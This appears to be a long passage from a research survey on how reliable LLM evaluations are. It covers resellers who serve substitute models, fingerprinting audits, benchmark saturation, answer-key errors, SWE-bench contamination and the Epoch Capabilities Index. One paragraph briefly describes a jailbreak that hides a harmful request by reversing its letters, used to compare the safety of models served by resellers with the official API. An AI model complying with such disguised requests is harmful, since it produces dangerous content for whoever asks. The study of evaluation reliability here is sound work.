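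This is good evidence that many of the endpoints weren't running the models they advertised, but weaker evidence about which models they were running. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test on which a model that small should do far worse. LLMmap may have correctly detected that the answers were unusual but misidentified their source. Four of the 11 mismatches also pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Such a substitution seems unlikely to save money, so these mismatches may partly reflect errors in the fingerprinting.

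A correct fingerprint didn't guarantee correct behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check on all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing questions, was about 37% on each, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers turned off its reasoning or cut it short to save money. They couldn't confirm this, though the nearly identical drop on all three suggests a common cause.

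Safety results also changed. The researchers used a jailbreak that hides a request by reversing its letters, and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so testing it through a reseller would have made it look safer than it is. Four of the 17 services have since closed, so nobody can repeat the experiments that relied on them.

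### Five simple questions

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper test, which relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, each model picks some more often than others, and models differ in which numbers they pick most. The researchers wrote five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. They sent each prompt 1,000 times to a trusted source, usually the developer's own API, and 50 times to the reseller.

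Suppose the real model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the reseller's picks it in 20 of 50. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if both came from the same model, gives a p-value of about 0.005. The auditor then combines the p-values from the five prompts by calculating

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

and converting T back into a single p-value, ½ − arctan(T)/π. A very small p-value makes its term huge, while a p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing. If the other four prompts all give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.025, so one revealing prompt can be enough.

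The study covered 16 models that were current in September 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. The reusable reference answers cost 6 to 96 cents.

The test also reacts to changes that don't alter the model. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits after moderate changes to its instructions, such as asking for answers in a particular format. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under larger changes, such as a long neutral text before the question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, passing at least 69% of audits under each minor change. Customers should therefore be careful about accusing a reseller of fraud. This sensitivity is partly useful to evaluators, because hidden instructions can also change benchmark results.

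Miao and colleagues also estimated what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model. When the true share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and less than 2 with 500. These figures come from simulations that drew on stored answers and assumed that the reseller diverts requests at random. A reseller who recognised the five prompts could send just those to the real model. For closed models, the reference answers come from the developer's API, so a pass only means that the reseller matches the developer and doesn't establish which model the developer was running at the time.

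### Faults and updates during a test

Evaluators who use the official API have more ordinary problems too. Brundage and colleagues list the following:

- limits on the number of requests that are so low they make a large test impractical
- bugs in the API that appear only after a benchmark has been running for hours
- very large, slow models that time out before they answer
- new reasoning settings that arrive without warning and break the testing software
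- providers that switch to quantized or weaker models when they are overloaded, and don't tell anyone
- updates in the middle of a test, which invalidate the earlier results

The list comes from the evaluators' own experience and doesn't include how often each fault occurs. Low limits mainly slow testing down, but some of the other faults can change a score without anyone noticing. For example, if the testing software marks a missing answer as wrong, timeouts will lower the scores of the largest models most. And if a model would score 80% before an update and 70% after it, and the update happens when a test is 60% complete, the final score will be 76%, which is wrong for both versions.

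An evaluator can check for model updates while the test is running. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) does this by repeatedly requesting a single token and checking whether the average log probabilities have shifted. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only if the API returns log probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic's returned none.

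When an evaluator sees only text, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend repeating a few questions that help identify the model every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw answers. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the system changes, because old findings can become misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator who detects an update halfway through an evaluation can start again or publish two partial results, but one with only a week of access may not have time to start again.

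## How fast benchmarks saturate

A benchmark score may reveal little about which model is better, even when a provider serves one unchanged model and no test question has leaked. Once the leading models score about equally well on a test, their ranking can depend on luck. This happened twice in language research between 2018 and the end of 2020.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, introduced in 2018, consisted of nine language-understanding tasks with private test data and a single average score. OpenAI's first GPT scored 72.8 and Google's BERT scored 80.2. To estimate the room left for improvement, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave the tasks to non-experts who had seen only brief instructions and 20 examples of each. These non-experts averaged 87.1. The best model's score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, and by early July another model had passed the human average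 with 88.4.

Several of GLUE's makers had already built a replacement, *SuperGLUE*. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 suggestions. They tried the suitable ones on people and on a BERT-based model, then dropped any that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the model. Eight tasks remained, including the two hardest from GLUE. At launch, the model scored nearly 20 points below people.

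That gap closed in less than 20 months. *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper that introduced the Microsoft model of the same name, reports that a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE on 29 December 2020, compared with 89.8 for people. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) suggested that SuperGLUE might soon need replacing too, but noted that a higher average didn't mean the model beat people on every task.

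A lead of 0.1 points is too small to show that a model beat people, because the human score was a rough estimate. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that for some tasks, SuperGLUE's makers took 100 random test questions and counted the majority answer of five workers as the human answer. A score near 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points. An average over eight such tasks would still have a standard error of about 1 point, ten times the model's lead. So nobody can say exactly when models overtook people on SuperGLUE, although they clearly caught up fast.

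### Thousands of progress curves

GLUE and SuperGLUE are famous partly because they saturated so quickly, so they may not be typical. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Its data run from 2008 to mid-2021 and come from Papers With Code, a website that tracked record scores. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time, too few to show much of a trend.

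The researchers kept benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over at least a year, and used an algorithm to group the curves of those records by shape. Some benchmarks use several measures of performance, so 654 benchmarks produced 1,079 curves. Of these, 460 (43%) rose steadily, 378 (35%) rose early and then flattened, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped.

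The 35% does not measure the share of benchmarks that saturate. A curve also flattens if methods stop improving or researchers lose interest, and Ott and colleagues could not separate these cases from tests that had reached their ceiling. A benchmark that the first few models nearly solved would never collect five records, so the fastest cases of saturation would be missing.

Papers With Code had also missed many record scores, which can make a rising curve look flat. The researchers sampled 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and found 14 with record scores. From these, they estimated that the website had captured about a third of all papers with record scores. Because the estimate depends on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to just over half.

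The 22% that jumped late are a good reason not to give up on a benchmark too early. A test that has shown no progress for years may start to separate models again when a better method appears.

### A definition and a sample of sixty

Ott and colleagues sorted curves by shape but did not define saturation numerically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a definition and applies it to 60 language-model benchmarks.

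The researchers began with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 model cards and technical reports, published between January 2022 and November 2025 by major developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had public documentation, clear scoring rules and a leaderboard with enough results. A search of highly cited papers found only two benchmarks that weren't already in the collection. The researchers then added some to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. For each of the final 60, they recorded the five best scores and 14 properties, such as its age and who had written the questions.

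The sample therefore covers tests that developers like to report, which are a small and unusual part of the thousands in Ott and colleagues' data. It's hard to know which way this biases the results, because developers may stop reporting a test once everyone does well on it or keep reporting it because readers recognise the name.

Under the definition, a benchmark is saturated if it meets two conditions:

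- the scores of the top models are statistically alike
- the best score is close to the benchmark's ceiling

If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and scores may spread out again as models improve. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. The definition doesn't include human performance, because a test can still rank models after they all outperform people.

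The second condition is hard to check because mislabelled questions can make a score of 100% impossible, and researchers rarely know how many there are. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. But this puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 99% or 30%, so every benchmark meets the second condition. In practice, they measure stagnation and saturation together.

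### The saturation index

The index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. The gap between them is divided by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m}

index = exp(−R²)

If first and fifth place are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

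In the usual formula for a standard error, m would be the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n instead, to keep the index from depending too strongly on the size of the test.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 88%. Dividing by the square root of 400, which is 20, gives a standard error of √[(0.0736 + 0.1056)/20], or 9.5 percentage points. R is then 4/9.5, or 0.42, and the index is about 0.84, which is high. Dividing by 400 instead, with the same scores, gives a standard error of 2.1 points, an R of 1.89 and an index of about 0.03, which is low.

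Using the reduced size, Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, with 14 rated very high. The paper's headline result that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated comes from this count.

### How much the count depends on the formula

The researchers also repeated the calculation with the full number of questions. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. The rest must have moved to a less saturated label, because a smaller standard error can only lower the index.

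Using all n questions raises the index to the power √n, which lowers any value below 0.9 to under 0.7 if the test has at least 12 questions. All 15 benchmarks in the "high" category would therefore lose that label. Some of the 14 in the "very high" category would also fall below "high", including MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition maths problems. At most 13 of the 60 benchmarks (22%) would still be rated "high" or "very high", instead of the headline 48%.

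Akhtar and colleagues work through five benchmarks in detail. The last column of this table applies the same formula to all the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
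| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Using the square root of the number of questions as the test size exaggerates the noise, especially on large tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the leader was 11.4 points ahead of fifth place. With the reduced size, that gap is 1.2 standard errors, so the two models would count as statistically alike under the paper's 95% criterion. With all 2,500 questions, it is 8.7 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. A 10,000-question test with scores around 90% would count as highly saturated even if the leader were 2.5 points ahead, which is about six standard errors when calculated from all the questions.

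Using the square root of n instead of n multiplies the standard error by the fourth root of n, which is about 7 for a test with 2,500 questions. The increase could be a rough allowance for errors other than the choice of questions, such as those from different prompts, which HELM's two versions of HellaSwag showed to be real. But there is no obvious reason why this allowance should grow in this way with the size of the test, and the researchers don't give one.

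Putting all the questions back would not be enough to fix the index. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of only 1.4 ordinary standard errors. This is a clear case of saturation, yet the index would be 0.14, or "low". The cut-offs are too strict for the full sample, because if five equally good models each took a separate test, luck alone would put first and fifth place about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, giving an index of about 0.07.

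Both 29 and 13 are therefore poor estimates of how many benchmarks can no longer separate the best models. A better estimate would come from comparing the models question by question, as Miller recommends, and adjusting for the selection of the leader and the fifth-placed model by their scores. That requires each model's answers, while the index needs only the totals on a leaderboard.

Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to revise or retire a test when its index stays high. Makers who rely on the published formula could retire a large test that still ranks models reliably.

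The index also does not reliably distinguish hard tests from easy ones. LiveBench had the highest index of the five although its best model scored only about 79%, so the models may just have stopped improving. The formula gives a higher index for a given gap between scores when they are near the middle of the scale, where sampling noise is greater. With 400 questions, scores of 52% and 48% give an index of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for 92% and 88%.

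### What distinguishes saturated benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent relationship with the index. Most of the properties they had expected to matter did not.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average saturation index was 0.51 for the newest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. The trend with age was not statistically significant. If the 60 benchmarks were split evenly among the three groups, the 11.6-point difference between the newest and oldest would have a standard error of about 16 points.

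The age result also comes from a single snapshot of each leaderboard. It shows how many benchmarks of each age were saturated, not how long they took to saturate, although the researchers word their hypotheses in terms of which tests saturate faster. Age seems to matter little. More than two fifths of the newest benchmarks already counted as highly saturated, at least by this formula.

Larger tests had lower indices partly because of how the index is calculated. The same two scores, 92% and 88%, give an index of 0.84 on 400 questions and 0.41 on 10,000. The lower indices correctly reflect that larger tests can detect smaller differences, but they don't show that models make slower progress on those tests.

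The same problem affects a statistical model that the researchers built to predict the index from all the properties at once. The model accounted for 88% of the variation, but one of its predictors was also used to calculate the index, and the model was fitted to only 60 benchmarks. The close fit therefore doesn't show that it could predict the index for a new benchmark.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, for example, had continued to distinguish between models for years. This may be the most useful result for people who design tests, but the researchers still consider age a possible explanation because the crowdsourced tests were older on average. Expert-written benchmarks can also saturate, as MATH-500 did.

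Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, which surprised many people who see secrecy as the main protection against leaked questions. The evidence is too thin to show that this protection is a myth, as the conference slides claim. The February 2026 preprint counts only eight private benchmarks, against 52 public ones. If four of the eight were saturated, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 22% to 78%, so private tests could saturate much less or much more often than public ones without the comparison revealing it. Secrecy also gives readers more reason to believe a score, even when every leading model scores 95% and the test can't rank them.

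The 31 benchmarks with open-ended questions were about as saturated as the 28 with multiple-choice questions. This result is firmer because the two groups were of similar size and age.

Several other differences shrank or disappeared when the researchers considered age:

- English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.
- Widely cited benchmarks had higher indices, but citations had no significant relationship with the index after an adjustment for age.
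- The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong labels or leaked questions, were more often saturated than the other 20, but they were nearly 21 months older.

Regular updates didn't reliably help either, since LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both had high saturation indices. Akhtar and colleagues still suggest that tests that change or are very broad may last longer, citing Dynabench and BIG-Bench. Neither is among the 60 benchmarks they studied, and they excluded BIG-Bench because its leaderboard data weren't good enough.

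Many leaderboards for the other benchmarks are out of date, and two leaderboards for the same test may use different prompts or scoring rules, so the researchers chose the ones they considered trustworthy. If a leaderboard lacks the newest models, its top five may look tied when a new model is well ahead, or spread out when the newest models have all caught up.

### Benchmarks filling up in 2026

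The paper's examples show how fast some scores rose, although the models in them, such as o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, are now well behind the best. For MATH-500, the paper lists a starting score of 6.9% in March 2021, from GPT-2, and a best score of 99.2%, from o3. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.8% with GPT-4 in November 2023 to 87.7% with Grok 4 within two years.

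*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says a new benchmark stays useful for only months. It calls a test "already dead" if the top model scores 80% at release, and recommends that the best models start between 0.1% and 10%. Ofir Press, who co-created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, goes further and wants questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

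Such a test would last longer, but at first it would be useless for comparing models. A benchmark on which every model scores zero has stagnated from the start. Akhtar and colleagues' index can't be calculated for it, because both the gap and its standard error are zero. Its makers would also have to guess which problems will matter by the time models can solve some of them. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the best models.

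Agent benchmarks have this problem too, although their tasks are longer and more realistic than exam questions. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight of them, including SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in real software and automated tests check the repairs. These tests are sometimes wrong, and the scores of adjacent agents in the top ten differed by less than the tests' errors. Correcting the errors changed the order of adjacent agents no more than randomly deleting a sixth of each agent's successes did. Moving up one place on this leaderboard is therefore almost no evidence that a developer's agent is better.

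ALE-Bench uses programming contests with graded scores. When Hu counted only whether each agent beat the median human, the top ten agents tied, but the contest scores still separated them. Nearly half of the runs beat the median human, and a pass-or-fail mark doesn't record the margin.

Hu therefore argues against the usual remedy of replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one. If the tasks stay the same, raising the pass mark only delays the next tie, while partial credit can keep distinguishing the models. When Hu re-ran Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, models with the same pass-or-fail result differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests had discarded.

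## What a saturated benchmark does and does not show

When the best models all score near a benchmark's ceiling, there are four main explanations. The models may have mastered the task. The test may have too few questions to reveal real differences between them. The answer key may contain errors, so that even a perfect model would score below 100%. Or developers may have trained their models on the test's questions, or on so much similar material that a high score is poor evidence of skill at anything else.

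| Explanation | Check | Can an outsider run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models have mastered the task | Read every remaining failure, then try new and reworded questions of the same kind | Yes, through an API, if the questions are public |
| The test is too small | Compare models question by question, then add questions and see whether a gap appears | Yes, with each model's answers or the money to collect them |
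| The answer key is wrong | Have experts re-mark the questions strong models fail, and a sample of those they pass | Only if the questions and key are public |
| Models trained on or towards the test | Compare scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty, and search the training data | The comparison, but not the search |

Some of these causes can be recognised from the results. If the answer key is wrong, models from different companies tend to give the same "wrong" answer. If the test is too small, the ranking changes when someone repeats the test with different questions. Mastery is the hardest to establish, because a researcher has to rule out the other three causes first. Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors in the answer key.

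### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem that the project's programmers have already solved, along with the code as it was before their fix. The model has to change the code so that two sets of hidden tests pass. One set fails until the problem is solved, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. Many of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

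By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the test were to blame. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One problem asked for a tool to read type hints in Python code, but its tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. In one of these problems, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

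The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and two other models above 96%. If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 passed 485 of the 500 problems, which must include at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones, unless someone had repaired the tests. The engineers may have been too pessimistic, or newer models may be better at guessing from the surrounding code what the tests require. The models may also have seen the answers.

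OpenAI has good evidence that some models had seen some of the benchmark's problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added it in a later release. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions in detail. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

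These results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this exposure raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorized. Its conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the evidence it released is not enough to establish it.

An outsider could repeat much of this audit, because the problems are public and questioning a model requires only an API. But having engineers do at least 828 reviews would be expensive, and reading a closed model's full reasoning usually requires the developer's help.

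How an evaluator runs the test can also hold scores down. When Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models and changed their token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. When scores plateau, it therefore makes sense to check the setup before blaming the models or the questions.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this test also. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In the audit, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

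These faults can lower scores, when overly strict tests reject good solutions, or raise them, when tests check too little and accept incomplete ones. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, including at least 105 that the engineers considered broken. Subtracting the share of broken tasks is therefore not enough to correct the score.

### Errors in the answer key

MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, has a similar problem. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers checked part of the exam by hand, tracing questions to their original sources where they could. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors and a finding that allowing for them can change how models rank in the subjects with the most errors. It also cites a practical ceiling of about 96% on ArabicMMLU, caused by wrong answers in the test itself.

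Errors can also make a test look harder than it is, so that models seem to have more room for improvement than they do. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam and re-tested eight models. Their scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had contained errors.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examined the failures that remained when models scored around 95%. Researchers often assumed that these were errors in the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues built "platinum benchmarks", cleaned so carefully that a model should be able to score 100%. They gave several models questions from 15 older tests and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

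| Test | Questions checked | Removed or corrected | Share of models' errors caused by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple maths problems) | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 300 | 27 | 48% |
| Winograd (pronoun puzzles) | 200 | 5 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 5% |

Researchers commonly assume that the remaining errors on a saturated benchmark come from faulty questions. That was mostly true for SVAMP but mostly false for the Winograd puzzles. On GSM8K, models averaged 10.1 errors before the faulty questions were cleaned up and 5.2 afterward. One Winograd puzzle describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" gets full of ink, and most of the models misidentified what "it" refers to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 although there was no remainder. Researchers had been about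 to abandon tests that still revealed real failures, though these models date from January 2025 or earlier and current ones may not make the same mistakes.

The GSM8K figures also show why the number of faulty questions doesn't determine the ceiling. Fixing 27 questions removed only about five errors per model, so the models had usually given the published answer even when the question was faulty. They may have read ambiguous questions as their writers did, or memorised the answers.

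This method misses a faulty question if every model agrees with the key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. If success on one question fits poorly with success on the others, an expert reviews that question. This approach found 16 invalid questions that the platinum revision had missed. An outsider can run the statistical part from published answers, without access to the models.

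An automated check can cover far more questions. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examines 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reports major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety and alignment, where scoring tends to be more complicated. Some of these automated verdicts are presumably wrong, but the results are a reason to check safety tests particularly carefully.

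### Whether the test measures what its name promises

Even with a perfect answer key, a test may measure something narrower than the ability it is named after. For example, a model might master a set of school maths problems without being good at reasoning in general. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the named ability.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

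A single expert made the main assessment of most papers in the review, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Its figures are good evidence of common gaps, but they don't show that any particular benchmark is invalid.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths and object only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. They also give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

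SWE-bench Verified has a similar gap between passing the tests and doing the job. Four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects would have rejected many of the AI-written fixes they reviewed for METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), even though those fixes had passed the tests. The sample covered only 95 of the 500 problems, but METR found it representative in terms of models' pass rates. An outsider can also run this check by paying people who know the work to judge the results.

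Comparing several tests can also help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard conditions. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a maths test predicts history scores as well as it predicts scores on other maths tests, it probably measures something more general than maths.

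### Retire, clean, enlarge or replace

The best next step depends on why the scores have bunched together. If the test is too small, its makers can add questions. Suppose one model scores 97% and another 96%, and exactly one of them is right on 3% of questions. On a 500-question test, the first model alone would be right on ten questions and the second alone on five, which could easily be luck. A tester would need about 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

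The new questions also need the right difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all similarly hard can separate models only within a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widens that range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

If the answer key is wrong, the makers should clean up the benchmark and re-test every model on the new version. They should also check a sample of the questions that models pass, because removing only the ones they fail will push scores up. Having AI rewrite the faulty questions is risky. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three models revised questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the revised questions had new flaws. *BenchMarker*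 (2026), the AI-based tool that checked the questions for flaws, also makes mistakes. Removing a bad question is safer than rewriting it, though removing many can change what the test covers.

If models have trained on a benchmark's questions, adding similar public ones won't help for long. The benchmark's makers need new questions and should keep some private. SWE-Bench Pro shows why people should audit a replacement before adopting it. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write coding tests from scratch, because old bug reports and fixes were never meant to be test questions.

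If models really have mastered the task, researchers can use the test to measure reliability instead of ranking models. A company that processes a million invoices would see 10,000 failures at a 1% failure rate, but only 100 at 0.01%. Measuring such low rates takes a large, clean test and repeated runs. By the rule of three, even a model that makes no errors on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions could have a failure rate of about 1%.

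Models that get the same score can also differ in cost. A Princeton University leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists the price of each run beside its accuracy. One agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% of the tasks for about $464. If another agent did as well for $50, most customers would prefer it.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide at the design stage what would lead them to revise or retire a benchmark. This seems wise, because by the time a benchmark saturates, its makers and model developers may have an interest in keeping it.

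### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

A researcher who retires a test can no longer use it to compare new models with old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to solve this by estimating one number for each model from its scores on many benchmarks, now 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model doesn't need scores on all of them. If old models were tested on A and B, and new ones on B and C, their results on B link all three tests.

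Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from the statistics of school exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The statistical model estimates all three at once from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

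The next table gives expected scores on two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. The first three rows are Epoch AI's, and the last two come from applying the formula to more capable models.

| Capability | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
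| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 165 | 98% | 83% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

On Epoch AI's index, a rise from 145 to 150 corresponds to 24 more points on ARC-AGI, while a rise from 165 to 170 corresponds to only one. WeirdML is worse at separating models near 145 but would continue to separate them for longer as they improve. The index can't recover information that a saturated test no longer provides. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so the index always needs some tests that the best models haven't solved.

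The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that this is false but treats it as a useful simplification. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. This is good convergent validity but weak discriminant validity, because a test of one subject predicts results in another subject almost as well as in its own. The correlations may reflect a general ability, or companies that put more resources into training may improve everything together.

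Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, named the main leftover pattern after Claude. A customer choosing a model for programming should therefore give more weight to coding tests than to the index.

The formula also assumes that scores can approach 100%. Suppose errors in the answer key limited ARC-AGI scores to 95%. From this test alone, the formula would give every model at that limit a capability of about 159, however good it was. Other tests would correct some of this, but the faulty one would still pull the estimate down. Leaked questions push it up. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may publish only flattering scores. To limit selective reporting, it runs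 its own tests and uses independent leaderboards.

The size of a step on the scale is also open to dispute. Epoch AI treats an increase from 100 to 110 as equal to one from 140 to 150, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this equality comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Epoch AI found that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make recent progress look faster, and compressing it could make this acceleration disappear. The finding is more credible because METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, also began to grow faster that year, though by only 40%.

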